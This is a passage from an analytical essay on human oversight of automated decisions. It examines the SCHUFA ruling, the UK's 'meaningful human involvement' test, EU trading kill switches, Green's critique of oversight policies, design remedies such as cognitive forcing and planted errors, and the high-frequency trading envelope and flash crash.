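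The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a bank could have an officer sign every refusal. The EU Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

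The judgment's test is how much the score influences the decision, rather than whose signature is on it. It doesn't specify how strong that influence must be, and a high rate of agreement with the score may not settle whether it was strong enough, for the same reason as in the Catalan prisons. The judgment also doesn't give a loan officer any new information about a score's faults.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A decision that an official signs without reviewing should count as solely automated, but the Act doesn't say how much the official must know for her involvement to be meaningful. The Act also permits more solely automated decisions than the previous law did, provided that people can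 obtain human intervention and contest the result. The test therefore determines when these safeguards apply, but doesn't guarantee that a person will decide.

### Kill switches and trading limits

The EU's rules for trading firms (RTS 6) require a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which is known as "kill functionality". Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to it. The firm must test its algorithms away from the live market and introduce them with preset limits. Other limits cap the price, value and number of orders, and monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

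These rules address both power and knowledge, but a person can still act too slowly. At Knight Capital's rate of loss, waiting five seconds for an alert would cost about $0.8 million, and taking ten minutes to decide whether to press the switch would cost $100 million. Automatic limits avoid the wait for a person's decision.

Limits on automated trading work only if firms set them tightly enough. If a program normally sends 100 orders a minute, a cap of 150 will quickly stop a fault that multiplies its orders, but a cap of 10,000 may never take effect. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, based on interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021, lists generous limits among the main threats to firms' controls, along with fatigue, complacency, cost pressures and too much reliance on outside expertise. It also found that firms mostly did their best to comply, though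 the interviewees came from the author's professional network, which may have favoured conscientious firms.

Supervisors lack the resources to examine every firm's algorithms, so RTS 6 relies heavily on firms to check their own. When the EU's markets regulator reviewed the rules, practitioners told it that the required stress tests could produce artificial results. Some wanted a team independent of the developers to run them. An earlier study by Coombs, cited in the interview study, found that some small firms openly failed to comply with a similar German law because they did not understand algorithms developed by others.

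| Rule | Power to act | Knowledge of when to act | Is a person's presence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Override and stop | Overseers need the means to understand, but the law sets no test | No, though proving more is difficult |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Human intervention when someone asks for it | Mostly what that person can point out | No, if the lender draws strongly on a score |
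| UK test | Depends on what counts as "meaningful" | Not specified | No |
| RTS 6 | Kill switch and automatic limits | Testing, monitoring and rapid alerts | No |

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks that many oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff be free to override an algorithm, and others demand that human involvement be meaningful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

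1. Governments rely on human oversight to protect people from faulty algorithms.
2. This works only if overseers can tell good outputs from bad ones and act on the difference.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably, even with explanations.
4. Oversight policies therefore protect people less than they promise to.
5. The promise still makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff.
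6. Governments should therefore make institutions justify an algorithm before they rely on people to oversee it.

Green proposes two stages of institutional oversight. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public, or bodies accountable to it, would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve the algorithm.

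The studies of overrides in an earlier section give the third premise considerable support. There were exceptions, such as the child-welfare screeners who caught many scores that were too low, but Green's argument requires only that a legislature can't assume overseers will succeed.

The fifth premise is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have bought if the law had not mentioned oversight. It could be true of some agencies, while others would have adopted the same system anyway. Robodebt, for instance, went ahead after officials had largely removed the human checks.

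Robodebt also shows a weakness in the proposal. Public review might have revealed the government lawyers' warning, or officials might have withheld it. Institutions, like people, can fail as overseers because they have bad information or want the project to succeed. Review would also delay the benefits of useful algorithms.

### Designing oversight, and owing people a human decision

One reply to Green is that oversight often fails because organisations design it badly. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight can help a designer find what is missing. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when an algorithm fails, find and correct its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone.

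This means that when people and AI together do worse than the AI alone, the result is weaker evidence that oversight is useless. If a bank's data supplier goes down, the bank needs someone who can switch to manual lending. That person doesn't have to beat the model on ordinary days, but the bank must still show that they can take over.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an organisation could measure. They also accept that oversight can fail easily and introduce errors of its own. Their position is closer to Green's than it first appears, since he too would allow oversight supported by evidence. The main question is who bears the risk while that evidence is missing. Green would make the agency wait, while a regulator who trusted good design could let it start and improve the arrangements as results came in. Waiting seems better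 when mistakes are severe and hard to reverse, as in detention, but a poor choice for a tool that sorts routine letters.

Another reply is that someone facing prison or the loss of a benefit may be owed a decision-maker who can listen, consider a reason nobody anticipated, and answer for the result. Even a very accurate score doesn't provide this, so on this view replacing the judge would wrong the defendant even if misconduct fell.

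The difficulty is that other people may be harmed. In the bail study, most judges' decisions led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, and some of that misconduct had victims. The argument also supports only a hearing before someone with real authority, because an officer who signs refusals she can't change neither listens nor answers for anything.

An organisation could reduce the cost by offering that hearing only on appeal, much as Article 22 does. But people who are ill, busy or unaware of their rights may never appeal. According to the complaint described earlier, very few patients appealed in the care insurance case.

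### Deciding before seeing the algorithm's answer

Particular working arrangements are easier to test than whole laws. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a recommendation. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutes for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing its answer, while others had to wait for the answer or ask for it.

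Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations than designs that gave the answer with an explanation. People still followed some wrong recommendations, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. The experiment was too short to show whether loan officers would still make a serious first judgement after a year, or would enter anything to see the score.

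If reading a file first takes three extra minutes, 200 files a day would take ten extra hours of staff time. The bank could require a first judgement only for scores near the cut-off, but its officers would soon realise that these files were all borderline. Also requiring one for some randomly chosen files would hide which were borderline.

### Planting known errors

Reviewers could be tested the way airport screeners are. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and afterwards shows the screener whether she caught them. This measures her attention, gives her practice and makes weapons seem less rare.

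People are much more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Planting errors might therefore help a reviewer catch real ones, though a reviewer who expects more errors will probably also raise more false alarms. She may also learn to recognise the planted errors, so good results on them might not carry over to real ones.

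An organisation also needs enough planted errors to judge a particular reviewer. If she catches half of all errors, her measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points through chance with 20 planted errors, and by about 5 with 100. Each planted error takes time that she could have spent on real work.

### Reviewing a sample

A rule that someone must check every case can leave them too little time to check any case properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes a study in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many still tried to check everything, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. This evidence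 comes from four small groups and concerns how the work felt to them. It doesn't show that selective checking catches more errors.

The case for random samples is mostly mathematical. If an algorithm gets 5% of cases wrong, someone who carefully reviews 60 random cases has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). If only one case in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 6%.

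Reviewing a sample of decisions is a good way to find common faults, but it protects few individuals. If the bank makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong, reviewing 60 will correct about three. The other 497 people benefit only if the bank uses what it found to repair the model and reopen old cases.

### When each decision looks reasonable

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people overseeing an AI system prevent discrimination. 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Gender bias was lower with the fair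 system, but participants' own biases still affected their decisions.

In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study found they needed guidance on when to override. Some may have lacked the right intentions, but they probably also lacked knowledge. Suppose a system recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. An overseer who sees one rejected woman at a time can easily find a plausible reason for each rejection. Counting the recommendations by sex would reveal the gap.

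That count requires data on the people concerned, which reduces their privacy. The AI Act as amended sets strict conditions for builders and deployers who use especially sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to look for bias. Building a fair system also takes work and may reduce accuracy. Still, the experiment suggests that an employer who worries about discrimination should change the system before adding more overseers.

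### Making actions reversible

People who miss a mistake can still limit the harm if they can undo it. Suppose a fault in a bank's algorithm makes it approve 50 bad loans an hour, and staff find the fault after six hours. If the bank pays out loans four hours after approval, it will have paid about 100 of the bad ones by then. If it waits a day, it will have paid none, but every honest borrower will wait an extra 20 hours.

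Stock exchanges reversed mistakes on a large scale after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, by cancelling more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from their level shortly before the worst of the fall. The cancellations helped people who had sold valuable shares for almost nothing. They also put buyers at risk, because a trader who had bought shares and then resold them could find that only her purchase had been cancelled. Fear of such cancellations may lead traders to withdraw from a falling market, when buyers are most needed.

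### An envelope around high-frequency trading

If overseers can't understand an algorithm, they may still be able to restrict what goes into it and what it can do. Philosophers and engineers call these limits an envelope. In *Constructing Envelopes*, Marti, Lawrence and Steele argue that people built one around US high-frequency trading between 2009 and 2016, even though no one fully understood the algorithms. They drew on 1,512 newspaper articles, transcripts of nine congressional hearings and 39 interviews.

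By their account, the envelope had three layers. Politicians and commentators first made fairness to small investors the standard for judging fast trading, though most of them knew little about the technology. Specialists then found that the exchanges contributed to the problem by selling fast traders better access and offering them special order types. One of these specialists, Brad Katsuyama, launched IEX, an exchange that slightly delayed orders and refused to sell such advantages.

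From 2014, regulators added a final layer of control by enforcing rules against exchanges and traders. They brought at least 20 enforcement actions against trading venues, including fines of $84 million for Credit Suisse and $70 million for Barclays. The New York Stock Exchange dropped 15 order types. One trading firm paid $8 million for sending about 12.6 million illegal orders.

This is the best case in the literature for controlling algorithms that no individual can follow. A regulator can ban an unfair order type without reading any trading program, and the ban applies to every program that might use it. Knowledge also passed between people who each had only part of it. The politicians' complaints prompted specialists to investigate, and the specialists showed regulators where to intervene. The loan officer and analyst in the first section needed a similar connection.

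But Marti and colleagues chose the case partly because these efforts had succeeded, so it can't show how often such efforts work. The trading firms were mostly small and did little to resist, and the market's regulators had clear roles. A large technology company operating in many industries would be much harder to control. The envelope was also slow. Some fines in the final phase were for conduct from as early as 2010.

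### Testing the claim against the flash crash

The envelope's builders wanted to make trading fair for small investors, which is a different goal from keeping the market stable. On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 9% in under 13 minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The crash shows how little the first layer could do alone. Politicians had been calling fast trading unfair for almost a year, but their criticism didn't force any program to slow down. The other two layers did not yet exist, so the crash doesn't refute the claim that the finished envelope worked.

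The large futures sale described earlier was for 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, according to the official report by the two US market regulators. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, for example, the program's target rose from 900 to 3,600, even if nobody wanted to keep what it sold.

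The fund's staff knew a safer way to do this. They had once made a sale of similar size over more than five hours, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. On May 6, the program finished in about 20 minutes.

An automatic limit helped end the fall in futures without anyone having to understand the other trading programs. At 2:45 p.m., the Chicago futures exchange's system paused trading for five seconds because further orders could have moved the price too far. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes.

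The pause supports the general idea of an envelope better than it supports Marti and colleagues' history, because the exchange had installed it before any of their three layers existed. It also suggests that limits on speed and price do more for stability than rules about fairness. After the crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. By August 24, 2015, the fairness rules were also largely in place. That day, prices swung so violently after the market opened that the automatic pauses halted trading more than 1,200 times. The pauses gave people time to find buyers but made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.
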